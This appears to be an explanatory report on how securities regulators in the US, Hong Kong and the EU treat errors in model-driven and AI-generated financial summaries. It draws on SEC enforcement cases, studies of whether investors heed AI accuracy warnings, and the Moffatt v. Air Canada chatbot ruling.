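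When Aegon tested its models more thoroughly in the summer of 2013, it found "numerous errors in logic, methodology, and basic math" in one of them. The total number of errors across the models eventually passed 50. Some were unit errors similar to AXA Rosenberg's, such as entering 1.77 instead of 1.77%, which makes the figure 100 times too large.

Aegon stopped using that model in September 2013 but did not tell investors or the funds' boards. By March 2014, Transamerica's fund adviser and its broker also knew about the errors. The adviser changed the prospectuses to state that the funds "may" use a model, and the broker withdrew some marketing material, but neither told investors why.

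Another Transamerica company, which advised retail clients, had repeated Aegon's claims without checking that the models worked. Its employees recognized the danger in 2011, when one wrote of the analyst that "we take the hit if he screws it up". The company never disclosed this risk to clients, and the SEC found it negligent.

The four companies paid $97.6 million, all of it for investors. The SEC's *Transamerica Entities to Pay $97 Million to Investors* (2018) divides this into $53.3 million in returned gains, $8 million in interest and $36.3 million in penalties. Two former Aegon managers paid penalties of $65,000 and $25,000. The settlement based each investor's payment on fees and commissions, so nobody had to prove that a particular error caused a loss.

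### Two Sigma left a known weakness open

Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager, also invests largely through computer models. The SEC's January 2025 order concerned a database that held some of the models' settings. Many employees could change these settings freely, even after the firm had approved a model for trading.

Two Sigma employees recognized the weaknesses by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models, which caused the firm to make investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made. The firm told clients after it discovered the changes, more than four years after employees had recognized the weaknesses.

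Two Sigma voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts, and paid $90 million in penalties. The SEC found that the firm had breached its duty to clients, lacked adequate written procedures and failed to supervise the employee. The penalties were also for agreements that required departing employees to state that they had not filed complaints with government agencies. Federal authorities later charged the employee with fraud.

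| | AXA Rosenberg | Transamerica and Aegon | Two Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff knew of the problem | June 2009 | Fall 2011 (poor checks) and summer 2013 (errors) | By March 2019 |
| Firm put it right | September to November 2009 | May 2014 to April 2015 | From August 2023 |
| Money for clients | $216.8 million | $97.6 million, including the penalties | $165 million |
| Penalties on the firms | $25 million | $36.3 million | $90 million |

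### Intent, recklessness and negligence

A firm acts with intent if it means to deceive. It is reckless if it falls far short of ordinary care and the danger of misleading investors is so obvious that the firm must have known about it. It is negligent if it merely fails to take reasonable care. Lawyers call the state of mind behind intentional or reckless deception *scienter*.

The invented company reported higher revenue and left its forecast unchanged. A broker that made up a forecast cut to generate trades would be acting with intent. A broker that published a cut its model had made up, after its software flagged the cut as unsupported, would probably be reckless. A broker that published it because nobody had tested the model could be negligent.

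An investment adviser can violate the Advisers Act through negligence alone. McDermott's *SEC charges firm for alleged conflicts disclosure failures* explains that Section 206(1) of the Act requires scienter, but Section 206(2) does not. The SEC used Section 206(2) against AXA Rosenberg's advisers even though Rosenberg had hidden the error deliberately. The orders against AXA Rosenberg and Transamerica call the violations "willful", but according to a footnote, this means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking the law.

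A broker can also be liable for negligence in some circumstances. Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act forbids obtaining money or property through a material false statement in the offer or sale of securities, and the SEC need not prove scienter. Transamerica's broker paid about $17.8 million under this provision for its part in selling the funds.

Section 17(a)(2) would be harder to apply to a digest about a listed company, because the broker is usually describing someone else's business rather than selling its own fund. The SEC would have to connect the false statement to an offer or sale and to money the broker received. Payment for a customer's order might provide that connection, but a monthly membership fee would be a weaker one. FINRA's ban on false statements would still apply, and FINRA would not have to show that the broker knew of the error.

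A publisher outside the Advisers Act mainly has to worry about Rule 10b-5, which requires intent or recklessness. Section 17(a)(2) can apply to anyone, but a publisher that sells only subscriptions is unlikely to obtain money through an offer or sale of securities. A careless error by an adviser could therefore breach federal securities law when the same error by a publisher would not.

Knowing that a model sometimes errs should not by itself make every false summary reckless, since newspapers also know that some of their articles will contain mistakes. But if a publisher's own tests show, say, that half its explanations for small cryptocurrencies have no support in the sources, continuing to publish those explanations as fact would be hard to defend as mere carelessness.

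### The SEC's distinction between error and fraud

The SEC's current leaders have promised more tolerance for honest errors. McGuireWoods reports that Sam Waldon, then acting director of enforcement, told the 2026 SEC Speaks conference that his division was bringing cases against those who "lie, cheat, and steal". David Woodcock, who took over as director in May, said the division was not focused on "honest mistakes that cause no investor harm". *SEC's Enforcement Director Delivers First Public Remarks* (Magee and Kernisky, 2026) reports that he also promised to consider "the difference between error and fraud" when setting remedies.

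Woodcock's assurance covers only mistakes that are both honest and harmless. An invented forecast cut that led customers to sell might not count as harmless, and a fault that managers had known about for months might not count as honest. All three settlements involved either large losses or claims that misled retail investors, so his remarks give little reason to think the SEC would now ignore similar conduct.

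The SEC took 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September, continuing a decline, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Paul Atkins, now the SEC's chairman, objected in 2007 to negligence-based liability under Rule 206(4)-8, which protects investors in funds and which the agency later applied to Aegon. But Snell & Wilmer's *Atkins SEC Continues Negligence-Based Enforcement Under Advisers Act Rule 206(4)-8* (2025) reports that the SEC still enforces the rule on that basis.

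In *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty*, Stradley Ronon goes further and expects the SEC to keep pursuing negligent disclosure failures even when investors suffer no financial harm. That expectation is somewhat at odds with Woodcock's remarks, but an adviser would be unwise to treat a speech about priorities as a change in the law.

### What a deployer should do about errors it expects

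The SEC penalized the three firms for misdescribing their models, for inadequate controls, and for failing to act on problems they knew about. It did not penalize any of them for poor forecasts, which investment models make all the time. A deployer of AI market summaries is therefore not in AXA Rosenberg's position merely because it knows before launch that some summaries will be false.

Scattered errors in 1% of summaries are more like a forecasting model's ordinary misses. Reading thousands as millions in every summary of one company's accounts is much closer to AXA Rosenberg's scaling error. Staff can identify the cause of such an error, estimate how many summaries it affected and fix it. A deployer therefore needs to find out how many errors the software makes and which of them share a cause.

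The Transamerica case supports measuring errors before launch. Aegon's plan to start testing later did not help it, and it missed its own deadline by more than a year. A company that buys its summaries from a vendor should also test them itself, since the SEC faulted Transamerica's advisory company for repeating another firm's claims without a reasonable basis. The advisory company's position was worse because it knew the vendor's model might be wrong and did nothing about it.

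AXA Rosenberg failed to estimate the damage from its error. To avoid the same failure after launch, staff who find a false summary should search for others with the same cause and work out how many people opened them. Comparing versions can also expose faults, as it did at AXA Rosenberg. Before releasing a new model, a deployer could run the old and new models on the same 1,000 news stories and have people examine the summaries that disagree. This would miss errors that both models make.

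The AXA Rosenberg case implies that fixing an error without telling clients is not enough when the firm owes them a fiduciary duty. The firm had fixed the last portfolios by November 2009, but clients did not learn of the error until April 2010. Similarly, if a broker or adviser replaced a false digest with an accurate one five minutes later, anyone who had read the first version would not know it was wrong. The broker or adviser could send a correction to everyone who opened the false digest, if it has kept records of who did.

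A deployer has to set a threshold for issuing notices, because minor errors such as misspelled names don't always need one. AXA Rosenberg's policy required staff to tell senior management about control failures that caused a loss of $25,000 or could cause one of $100,000, but staff ignored it. If each false summary cost readers $1,250 in total, one would fall far below those limits, but a single fault behind 80 of them would reach $100,000. Counting each summary as a separate incident would hide the combined loss. The threshold should be lower for errors that could prompt a trade, such as an invented forecast cut, than for errors in background details.

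Two Sigma's case is the most useful on fixing known faults because a summary service could easily have the same weakness. The service's behavior depends on written instructions, a list of sources, and the score at which a detector blocks a draft. An employee under pressure to publish more summaries could raise that score and let through more false ones. The firm running the service should restrict who can change these settings, require a second person's approval, and record every change.

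No deployer can fix hallucination completely, and the Two Sigma case does not imply that deployers must, because that firm could have restricted access to its database with ordinary technical measures. Where no such fix exists, a deployer can narrow the product, for instance by showing only figures, without explanations, for the companies on which its model does worst. Rosenberg wanted to leave the correction until the next version, and waiting for a better language model is a similarly poor answer if the current one keeps producing the same serious error.

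### Where the analogy fails

The biggest difference is that the three firms' models managed money or supported investment products, while a summary only gives traders information. AXA Rosenberg's error changed portfolios directly, so a consultant could estimate what each client would have earned without it. A reader of a false summary may ignore it, check it or trade for another reason, and even if she sells straight away, the deployer did not make the trade.

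This makes compensation based on losses difficult, but the SEC can instead seek the return of money that a firm gained from its violation, as in the Transamerica case. Armstrong Teasdale's *Setting the Tone* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court confirmed in *Sripetch v. SEC* that the agency can do this without showing that victims lost money. If 100,000 members had each paid $5 a month for six months, their fees would total $3 million. A firm could object that much less of this money came from false summaries, because the membership included other services and most of the summaries were accurate.

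The legal duties differ too. The SEC's findings against the firms as advisers rested heavily on their duties to clients and on what they had told clients about their own products. A publisher owes its readers no such duty, and a broker that shows everyone general news has made no recommendation. These cases therefore strongly support disclosure by an adviser that sends clients false summaries, but they give much weaker support for legally requiring a newspaper to contact each reader. The newspaper may still have good reasons to publish a correction.

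Readers can check a summary more easily than AXA Rosenberg's clients could have checked its code, which counts somewhat in a deployer's favor. It counts for less if the deployer sells the summary as a way to avoid reading the company's announcement.

If software trades on the summary, informing customers is no longer separate from managing their money. Robinhood's agents could trade this way once a customer has turned off approval of each trade. A hallucination would then cause the trade directly, much as the scaling error did at AXA Rosenberg. The firm's logs could also contain the false claim, the order and the price, which would make the customer's loss far easier to calculate.

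## Whether warnings protect readers or firms

Firms that cannot prevent every hallucination usually warn their readers. Robinhood, for example, states that the accuracy of its digests is not guaranteed. Such a warning protects readers only if it changes what they do, and there is little evidence that it does. It can help a firm defend against some legal claims, but most of the firm's regulatory duties still apply.

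### What young investors already know

On July 24, 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood they should check the sources it cites. Most of them would therefore learn nothing new from a warning that AI makes mistakes.

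They knew less about their legal position. The FCA found that 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation from an official scheme if AI advice went wrong. The FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, although it would probably regulate a tool built specifically to give financial advice. A warning about accuracy does not correct these mistaken beliefs about regulation and compensation.

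The survey also found that 38% think it is "fine" to make an investment decision based solely on what AI tells them, though they may not do so themselves. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% of respondents think both that users should check AI's sources and that deciding on AI alone is fine (86% + 38% − 100%). Perhaps they regard checking as good practice but not essential. Either way, they already accept the message of a typical warning without concluding that they need to act on it.

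The figures come from a single day on a research platform, whose users may be more comfortable with AI than other young investors. AI use was also common among the 2,175 retail investors surveyed for *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024). Nearly half already used generative AI to process financial information or inform their decisions.

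### How closely people follow AI

The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, published in 2024, describes an experiment on how people use investment suggestions from AI. The commission, the Canadian province's securities regulator, ran it with the Behavioural Insights Team, a behavioral research company. The 7,771 participants, all living in Canada, divided a hypothetical $20,000 among shares, fixed income (such as bonds) and cash. Most first received a suggestion from a fictional firm, either from an adviser named Alex, from Alex using an AI tool, or from an AI tool named Kai.

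Participants followed the AI's suggestions about as closely as the human's. They followed suggestions from Alex with an AI tool most closely, deviating from them 8.9% less than from suggestions by Alex alone, but this difference did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. The researchers concluded that Canadians may have no clear aversion to AI advice, but they did not prove that people treat AI and human advice identically.

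Some suggestions were deliberately unsound. For example, a cautious investor might be advised to put 75% in shares, when the sound suggestion was 20%. Participants deviated 74% less from sound suggestions than from unsound ones. Many may have recognized bad advice, or the sound suggestions may have been closer to what they already wanted. In the first round, the unsound suggestions included 20% in cash, and participants followed them more closely than the sound ones because they liked holding about that much, so the researchers repeated that part of the experiment with less cash. Even then, unsound suggestions materially affected people's choices, whether the advice came from a person or from AI.

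Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured how far people follow AI recommendations. In 2024 they asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two AI recommendations, one riskier than the other, and could revise their initial allocation. Most (81%) revised it, and 95% of those moved toward the recommendation, on average about halfway.

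Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. If one recommendation put 40 percentage points more into risky products than the other, the final portfolios would differ by roughly 15 points. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation had no detectable effect.

These employees partly protected themselves by giving weight to their own first choice. That is harder to do with a hallucinated fact. Someone who planned to hold 30% in shares can move partway toward a suggestion of 60%, but a reader who sees an invented cut to a forecast usually has no estimate of her own to weigh against it.

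### When a chatbot makes readers overconfident

In three experiments reported in *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability* (Croom, 2025), participants used AI to understand companies' financial information, which is much closer to reading an AI market summary. In the first, they answered questions about two companies' earnings releases. One group typed questions to a fictional tool called FinGPT, which displayed its replies word by word. A second group saw the same questions and replies as fixed text, and a third worked without the tool.

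Participants who had chatted with FinGPT rated their ability to answer such questions without help higher than the other two groups rated theirs. Yet they did worse on a quiz about the information than those who had read the same replies as fixed text. Croom argues that people who steer a conversation start to credit themselves with the tool's abilities. In the third experiment, this happened only with more complex tasks, and participants' higher opinion of themselves made them more willing to invest.

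This is a reason to worry more about chat assistants than about digests, even when both contain the same sentences. A warning that AI makes mistakes only describes the tool, so a customer who overrates her own understanding may still expect to notice any mistake herself. Croom did not test this directly, because the experiments compared ways of presenting the tool's answers rather than comparing true answers with false ones.

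Summaries also influence which subjects investors consider. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI Summarized Disclosures* reports a field experiment that provided AI summaries of some companies' disclosures. According to the abstract in ABFER's *Annual Conference*, those companies received 46% more investor questions than the others. The questions also followed the summaries' topics more closely and were more likely to come from less experienced investors. The researchers present this as a benefit, and it probably is one when the summary is accurate and covers the main points. If the summary omits an important risk, a general warning about errors won't show readers what to ask about.

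### Testing the warning itself

None of these experiments compared people who saw an accuracy warning with people who did not. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) did, but with only 52 participants. Participants rated short passages about finance, medicine and AI that had no disclaimer, a disclaimer in small or bold print at the end, or a banner at the top. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and the disclaimer's position had no statistically significant effect on how much influence participants said it had.

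The measure of influence was poor, since participants rated the disclaimer's influence at an average of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 for the bold version. The finance disclaimer stated only that the passage was general information and not financial advice, so it did not warn about errors. A few participants commented that a disclaimer made the AI seem more honest, which is plausible, but their comments are not enough to establish the paper's claim that disclaimers create overconfidence.

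A convincing test would have to observe real trades by a large number of readers. Suppose, as before, that a false summary raises the share of readers who sell within an hour from 1.5% to 2%, and that a warning prevents half of the extra sales. The share who sell would then be 2% without the warning and 1.75% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 46,000 readers in each group.

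Only a large broker could run such a test. It could randomly vary the wording of its notice and wait for errors to occur, so it would not have to plant false information. It could also measure how many customers open the original source, which is easier to study than selling because it is more common. Until someone runs such a test, a firm has no good basis for assuming that its warning prevents harm.

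### Air Canada and its chatbot

Courts and tribunals consider whether the reader was entitled to rely on the text. A well-known example is a Canadian case involving a chatbot and an airline ticket.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website said that customers who had already traveled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked from the chatbot's answer explained that the airline did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets there and back for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused the partial refund.

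In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. To succeed in such a claim, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was false or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that they reasonably relied on it, and that their reliance caused a loss.

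Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The link to the correct policy did not excuse the airline, since a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. FINRA similarly does not let brokers use a link to correct a statement that is false on its face.

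Moffatt received C$650.88, the difference between the price paid and the price with the discount, plus interest and fees.

The Moffatt ruling carries little legal weight, and American courts don't have to follow it. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and Hedley's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), a message to an academic mailing list, calls it a low-level decision with only a superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision does not establish that the chatbot used a language model.

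The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada also leaves open what effect a disclaimer would have. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal rejected that defense for lack of evidence. The tribunal did not consider a notice telling customers to verify the chatbot's answers. Such a notice would have made it easier to argue that Moffatt's reliance was unreasonable, though the airline would still have had to explain why it offered customers answers they were not supposed to rely on.

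The tribunal's reasoning partly fits a broker's AI market summary, because the broker chose to put the text in its app and can hardly blame the model as if it were a separate party. But Air Canada was describing its own fares, which it knew better than anyone, while a broker usually describes another company.

The loss is also harder to establish. A customer might sell 100 shares at $47 because a summary falsely reported a forecast cut. If the shares are worth $50 when the broker corrects the summary, she has lost $300 and could argue that she would otherwise have kept them. If they have fallen to $44, selling saved her $300 and she has no loss to claim.

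### Disclaimers that are themselves misleading

Some notices warn readers that a text may be wrong, while others disclaim the firm's liability for errors. Lawyers call a contract term that limits an investment adviser's liability a hedge clause, and the SEC treats these clauses with suspicion when advisers use them with retail clients.

The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) states that clients cannot waive an adviser's federal fiduciary duty, though the adviser and client can agree on what the service includes, such as a single financial plan instead of continuous management.

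The SEC objects to hedge clauses because clients may believe them. The law may make a waiver void, but a client who does not know this may never complain or sue. The agency therefore sees "few (if any)" situations in which an adviser may use such a clause to disclaim liability that a retail client cannot legally waive. Adding that the client keeps any rights that cannot be waived generally does not fix the problem, because a layperson will not know which rights those are.

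The SEC applied this view in January 2026 to two affiliated advisers in Florida and Texas whose clients were mostly retail investors. *In the Matter of FamilyWealth Advisers, LLC and FamilyWealth Asset Management, LLC* (2026) quotes agreements that excluded liability except for serious misconduct such as gross negligence or bad faith. One clause included a statement that it did not waive clients' rights under securities law. Another, in use until 2024, required clients to cover losses the firms incurred by violating securities law.

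The SEC found that the language as a whole could mislead clients into not using their rights, which breached Section 206(2) of the Advisers Act. The firms' compliance manuals had prohibited such clauses. FamilyWealth Advisers agreed to pay an $85,000 penalty, though the order also covered violations unrelated to the hedge clauses. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings. McDermott's *SEC targets investment advisory agreements with latest settlement* notes that the SEC did not claim that any client was actually misled.

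An adviser that sends clients AI market summaries can safely warn that a language model sometimes invents facts. The adviser takes a legal risk if it adds that clients use the summaries entirely at their own risk and cannot hold it responsible for errors. That statement could discourage a client with a valid negligence claim from suing, and the adviser could break the law by including it even if every summary were accurate.

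The SEC's 2019 interpretation does not govern brokers unless they are also advisers. However, Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act, SEC rules under it, or the rules of a self-regulatory organization such as FINRA, so a broker cannot use its customer agreement to avoid FINRA's ban on false statements.

### Congress questions disclaimers about trading agents

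Brokers' disclaimers go further when customers connect AI agents from other companies to their accounts. In a June 23, 2026, letter to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins, members of Congress wrote that brokers do not guarantee that an agent's output is accurate, complete or suitable, and state that they do not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the agents (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). According to the letter, brokers also warn that agents may make mistakes, misinterpret instructions or act on outdated information.

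Eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC 13 questions about agentic AI trading, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026). They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent can "alter, limit, or absolve" a broker's obligations, including supervision and Regulation Best Interest. They also asked about the liability of the agents' developers and whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents acting on hallucinated information. The lawmakers requested a written response by July 31, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026).

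The letter does not change the law, but the question about brokers' obligations is a good one. The answer should depend on what the broker does. If a customer brings her own agent and the broker only carries out the agent's orders, the broker can reasonably argue that the agent's reasoning is not the broker's own communication or recommendation. The broker would still have its ordinary duties when handling the orders.

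That argument is much weaker if the broker selects the agent, promotes it to customers or supplies the summaries it trades on. A statement that the broker does not recommend the agent would then conflict with the broker's marketing. If the agent sells because the broker's digest contained an invented forecast cut, the broker remains responsible for the digest, no matter who built the agent.

### What a warning can change

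The effect of a warning depends on its wording. The examples in the table apply mainly to American brokers and advisers.

| Wording | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| "AI wrote this text, and it may contain errors" | Prompt readers to check, and make unquestioning reliance less reasonable | Make a false statement accurate or excuse a lack of testing |
| "This is not a recommendation" | Help explain the purpose of general information | Cancel a suggestion to buy or sell in the same text |
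| "We do not monitor your account" | Correct a false expectation that the firm will warn the customer when to sell | Remove the duty to supervise what the firm publishes |
| "We accept no liability for errors" | Possibly limit some claims under a contract | Remove rights that customers cannot waive |

A warning can also count against the firm. If a firm tells customers that its model hallucinates, it can hardly argue later that nobody could have foreseen a hallucination. Its failure to test the model is then harder to excuse.

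A warning that appears on every summary also doesn't show readers which summaries are wrong. In the earlier example of a broker with 100,000 summaries a day, about 5,850 contained an error. A reader who followed the warning and checked every summary would check about 17 for each faulty one she found. Most people would soon stop, especially if they opened the summary to save time.

The broker could instead put a warning only on summaries that its detector flags. About half of those would contain an error, so the warning would be much more informative. However, about 1,170 faulty summaries would carry no warning, and readers might trust them more as a result.

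Selective warnings also create a legal problem, because a broker that publishes a claim its own detector has flagged could be considered reckless. The broker would do better to withhold the claim until someone has checked it, and to use specific warnings where the sources themselves are uncertain, such as when an analyst is guessing why a share fell.

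## Hong Kong's and the European Union's instructions on language models

American regulators mostly apply general rules to AI-written text, but Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) issued a circular in November 2024 that deals only with language models. For the riskiest uses, the SFC expects firms to have a person check the text before a customer sees it. The EU's European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published a statement on AI in May 2024 that does not require this.

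### Who must follow the Hong Kong circular

The circular, which the consultancy ComplianceDirect reprinted in its newsletter, took effect immediately. It applies to licensed corporations, the firms the SFC licenses to deal in securities, advise on them or carry on other regulated business. Brokers must follow it whether they built the model, bought it from a vendor or downloaded an open-source one. It does not cover newspapers or chatbot companies without a license.

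The SFC describes hallucination as "plausible responses to enquiries which are in fact wrong". Like FINRA's definition, this one depends on whether a response is true, not on whether it matches a source. The SFC also includes a model's tendency to repeat a user's opinion, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a customer asks why the invented company with $412 million in revenue cut its forecast, when the forecast did not change. A model that gives a reason instead of correcting the customer has hallucinated in this sense.

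The first of the circular's four core principles makes senior managers responsible for a model from design to retirement, with staff who understand both the technology and the business.

The second concerns testing. Firms must validate a model before approving it and again after any material change, and where practicable, people other than its developers should validate it. Tests must cover the whole system, from the user's question to the answer, including the software that retrieves documents. Such tests would catch faults in the code around the model, like those in the FinVeriQA prototype.

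The third principle covers cybersecurity and data, including attacks that trick a model into giving wrong answers. The fourth requires firms to investigate and monitor their vendors. The SFC warns firms to assess products sold as eliminating hallucination, because such products have limitations.

A firm that uses an off-the-shelf product without customizing it must meet the requirements on validation and monitoring, but not those on model development. Adding retrieval-augmented generation counts as development, so a broker that feeds news articles to a third-party model would normally have to meet the development requirements too.

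### Which summaries are high-risk

The SFC generally considers it high-risk to use a language model to give investors recommendations, advice or research, because faulty output could lead a firm to recommend an unsuitable product or could misinform investors who make their own decisions.

It is less clear whether an AI market summary counts as a high-risk use. The SFC lists summarizing information separately from generating research reports, which suggests that it does not regard every summary as research. But it also tells managers to identify high-risk uses by considering how inaccurate output could harm clients, and a summary that invents a cut to a company's forecast can harm a shareholder whatever the firm calls the summary.

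Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Ordinance also defines advising on securities broadly, to include issuing analyses or reports to help readers decide whether to buy or sell. A firm that advertised summaries as a way to "form a thesis" before a trade, as Robinhood did in Britain, could hardly claim that they had another purpose. The safer reading is that a summary explaining why a share moved is high-risk, while a report of only the price and trading volume is not.

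The SFC requires four further safeguards for high-risk uses. The first is validation and monitoring to raise factual accuracy to a level suited to the use. The SFC does not specify a numerical level.

The second is a "human in the loop" who reviews the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. The reviewer would need the company's announcement as well as the article that the model summarized.

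Third, firms must test whether rewording a request changes the answer. A tester could ask a chat assistant why the shares fell, what the company reported, and why its revenue dropped. The last question wrongly assumes that revenue dropped, and the assistant should correct it. Customers get a digest without typing a request, so to test digests the firm would vary its own instructions. Consistent answers are only partly reassuring, because the small models in Wang's tests repeated some wrong answers every time.

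Finally, firms must tell customers that they are dealing with AI and that its output may be inaccurate. For high-risk uses, firms must repeat this at every interaction.

### What review would mean for a live summary

As with American digests, reading every version of a summary would be impractical. Hong Kong's stock exchange trades continuously for five and a half hours on a normal day. If summaries of 500 shares changed every five minutes and each review took three minutes, a broker would need 300 people reading throughout the session.

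The delay would be a smaller problem than the cost. A text drafted at 10:00 would appear at 10:03 and stay up until the next one replaced it at 10:08, so readers would see text three to eight minutes old instead of zero to five.

A firm could comply much more cheaply by using a language model to update less of the text. Ordinary code can update prices, volumes and reported figures, and the circular does not cover text written without a language model. The model would draft a new explanation only when there was news. At four drafts per share per day, 500 shares would need 2,000 reviews, or about 18 people, and more on days when many companies publish results. The firm should also hide the old explanation while a new one awaits review, because an announcement at 10:10 can make a text that was correct at 10:00 false.

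Chat assistants are harder to fit into this scheme, because customers expect an answer within seconds. If a person had to read every reply first, the service would resemble messaging a human adviser. A broker could limit the assistant to factual questions and have its staff handle anything close to advice.

The SFC lets firms apply the whole circular in proportion to the risk. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI* that reviewing everything may be impractical for some activities and that the SFC allows flexibility case by case. The circular also encourages firms to discuss high-risk plans with the SFC early. A broker that wanted to review only a sample of its summaries would be wise to raise that plan early too.

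### How ESMA applies existing law

ESMA's *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) gives initial guidance on MiFID II, the existing EU law on investment services. The guidance applies to investment firms and banks that provide these services to retail clients. It also covers employees' use of ChatGPT without their managers' knowledge.

MiFID II requires information that firms give clients to be fair, clear and not misleading. A broker's summary that included an invented forecast cut would fail that standard even if it contained no recommendation. ESMA applies the same standard to what firms tell clients about their use of AI, and expects them to tell clients when they are talking to a chatbot.

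MiFID II's suitability rules apply only to advice and portfolio management. Advice means a personal recommendation that a firm presents as suitable for a particular client or bases on her circumstances. A summary shown to every customer is not advice, but a chat reply telling a 67-year-old to hold less of a share probably is. ESMA asks firms to test their tools for accuracy and for performance in extreme market conditions. A good test for a summary service would be a day of contradictory headlines, such as the day in April 2025 when a tariff pause was falsely reported.

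A firm's management body remains responsible for the firm's decisions, "irrespective of whether those decisions are taken by people or AI-based tools". Firms must also keep records of clients' complaints and of how they use AI, including the data sources, the algorithms and any changes to them.

ESMA does not expressly require a person or software to check each finished text before it goes out. It asks for controls before delivery on the information "supplied to and/or utilised by AI systems", and for frequent checks after delivery on the process that produced the text. Between these two stages, a model can hallucinate by misreporting a correct article. The general duty to test tools would reduce such errors.

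In March 2025 ESMA warned investors directly that AI tools can give inaccurate or misleading information, and told them not to rely on such tools alone.

### When a summary is an investment recommendation

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation separately defines an investment recommendation as information meant for the public that explicitly or implicitly suggests an investment strategy for a security or its issuer, including opinions on the security's present or future value. A private chat answer generally falls outside this definition, though it may be advice under MiFID II.

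The threshold depends on who produces the text. For investment firms, banks, independent analysts and others whose main business is producing recommendations, an indirect proposal is enough. Text from anyone else meets the threshold only if it directly proposes a particular investment decision.

Suppose a model's summary of the invented company says the shares "look cheap after today's fall". This is probably an investment recommendation if it comes from a broker, because it gives an opinion on value and implies that buying makes sense. It probably isn't one if it comes from a general newspaper, because it doesn't directly propose a decision. "Consider trimming" would probably count as a recommendation from either source. A plain report that the shares fell 6% after results wouldn't count from either, even if it misstated the results.

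Anyone who produces a recommendation must take reasonable care to present it objectively, and must disclose interests and conflicts. Detailed rules require producers to separate facts from opinions, flag doubts about a source's reliability, and be able to substantiate the recommendation if a regulator asks. A model that states an analyst's guess as fact would break the rule on separating facts from opinions. Journalists are exempt from the detailed rules if they are subject to equivalent standards, including self-regulation.

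Brokers' digests often draw on analysts' ratings, so the rules for passing on other people's recommendations are also relevant. A firm that publishes a summary of someone else's recommendation must make the summary clear and not misleading, and must identify the original.

A false summary can also break the regulation without recommending anything. A person commits market manipulation by spreading information that is likely to give false signals about a security's price if they "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false. This is easier to prove than the intent or recklessness that America's Rule 10b-5 requires. Even a broker that had no warning of the error might be liable if it had never tested its model.

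### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest obligations on systems it classes as high-risk. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives recruitment, creditworthiness assessment, education, law enforcement and border control as examples. The Act's list does not include market summaries or investment advice as such, so a chatbot that Hong Kong treats as high-risk would usually not be high-risk under the AI Act.

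The recent delays to the Act therefore make little difference to summaries. An amending regulation came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. It moved the obligations for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for systems built into products to August 2, 2028.

The transparency rules in Article 50, which have applied since August 2, 2026, matter more. Users must be told that a chatbot is AI unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text must mark the output in a form that software can read. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that systems already on the market in August had until December 2, 2026 to comply with the marking rule. A broker that offers summaries under its own brand may count as the provider even if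 another company trained the model. A properly marked summary can still be false, because the mark only shows where the text came from.

Article 50 also gives publishers an incentive to use human reviewers. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Bloomberg's journalists can remove summaries, but staff complained that they could not stop errors from appearing. Being able to remove a summary only after publication may not be enough to qualify for the exception.

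Authorities gained their enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, but according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), enforcement can begin in practice only once member states have set up the authorities.

### Whether a person must read the text first

| Text from a regulated firm | Hong Kong | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and reported figures, inserted by ordinary code | No | No |
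| An AI explanation of a price fall, shown to everyone | Yes, if the firm classes it as high-risk | No |
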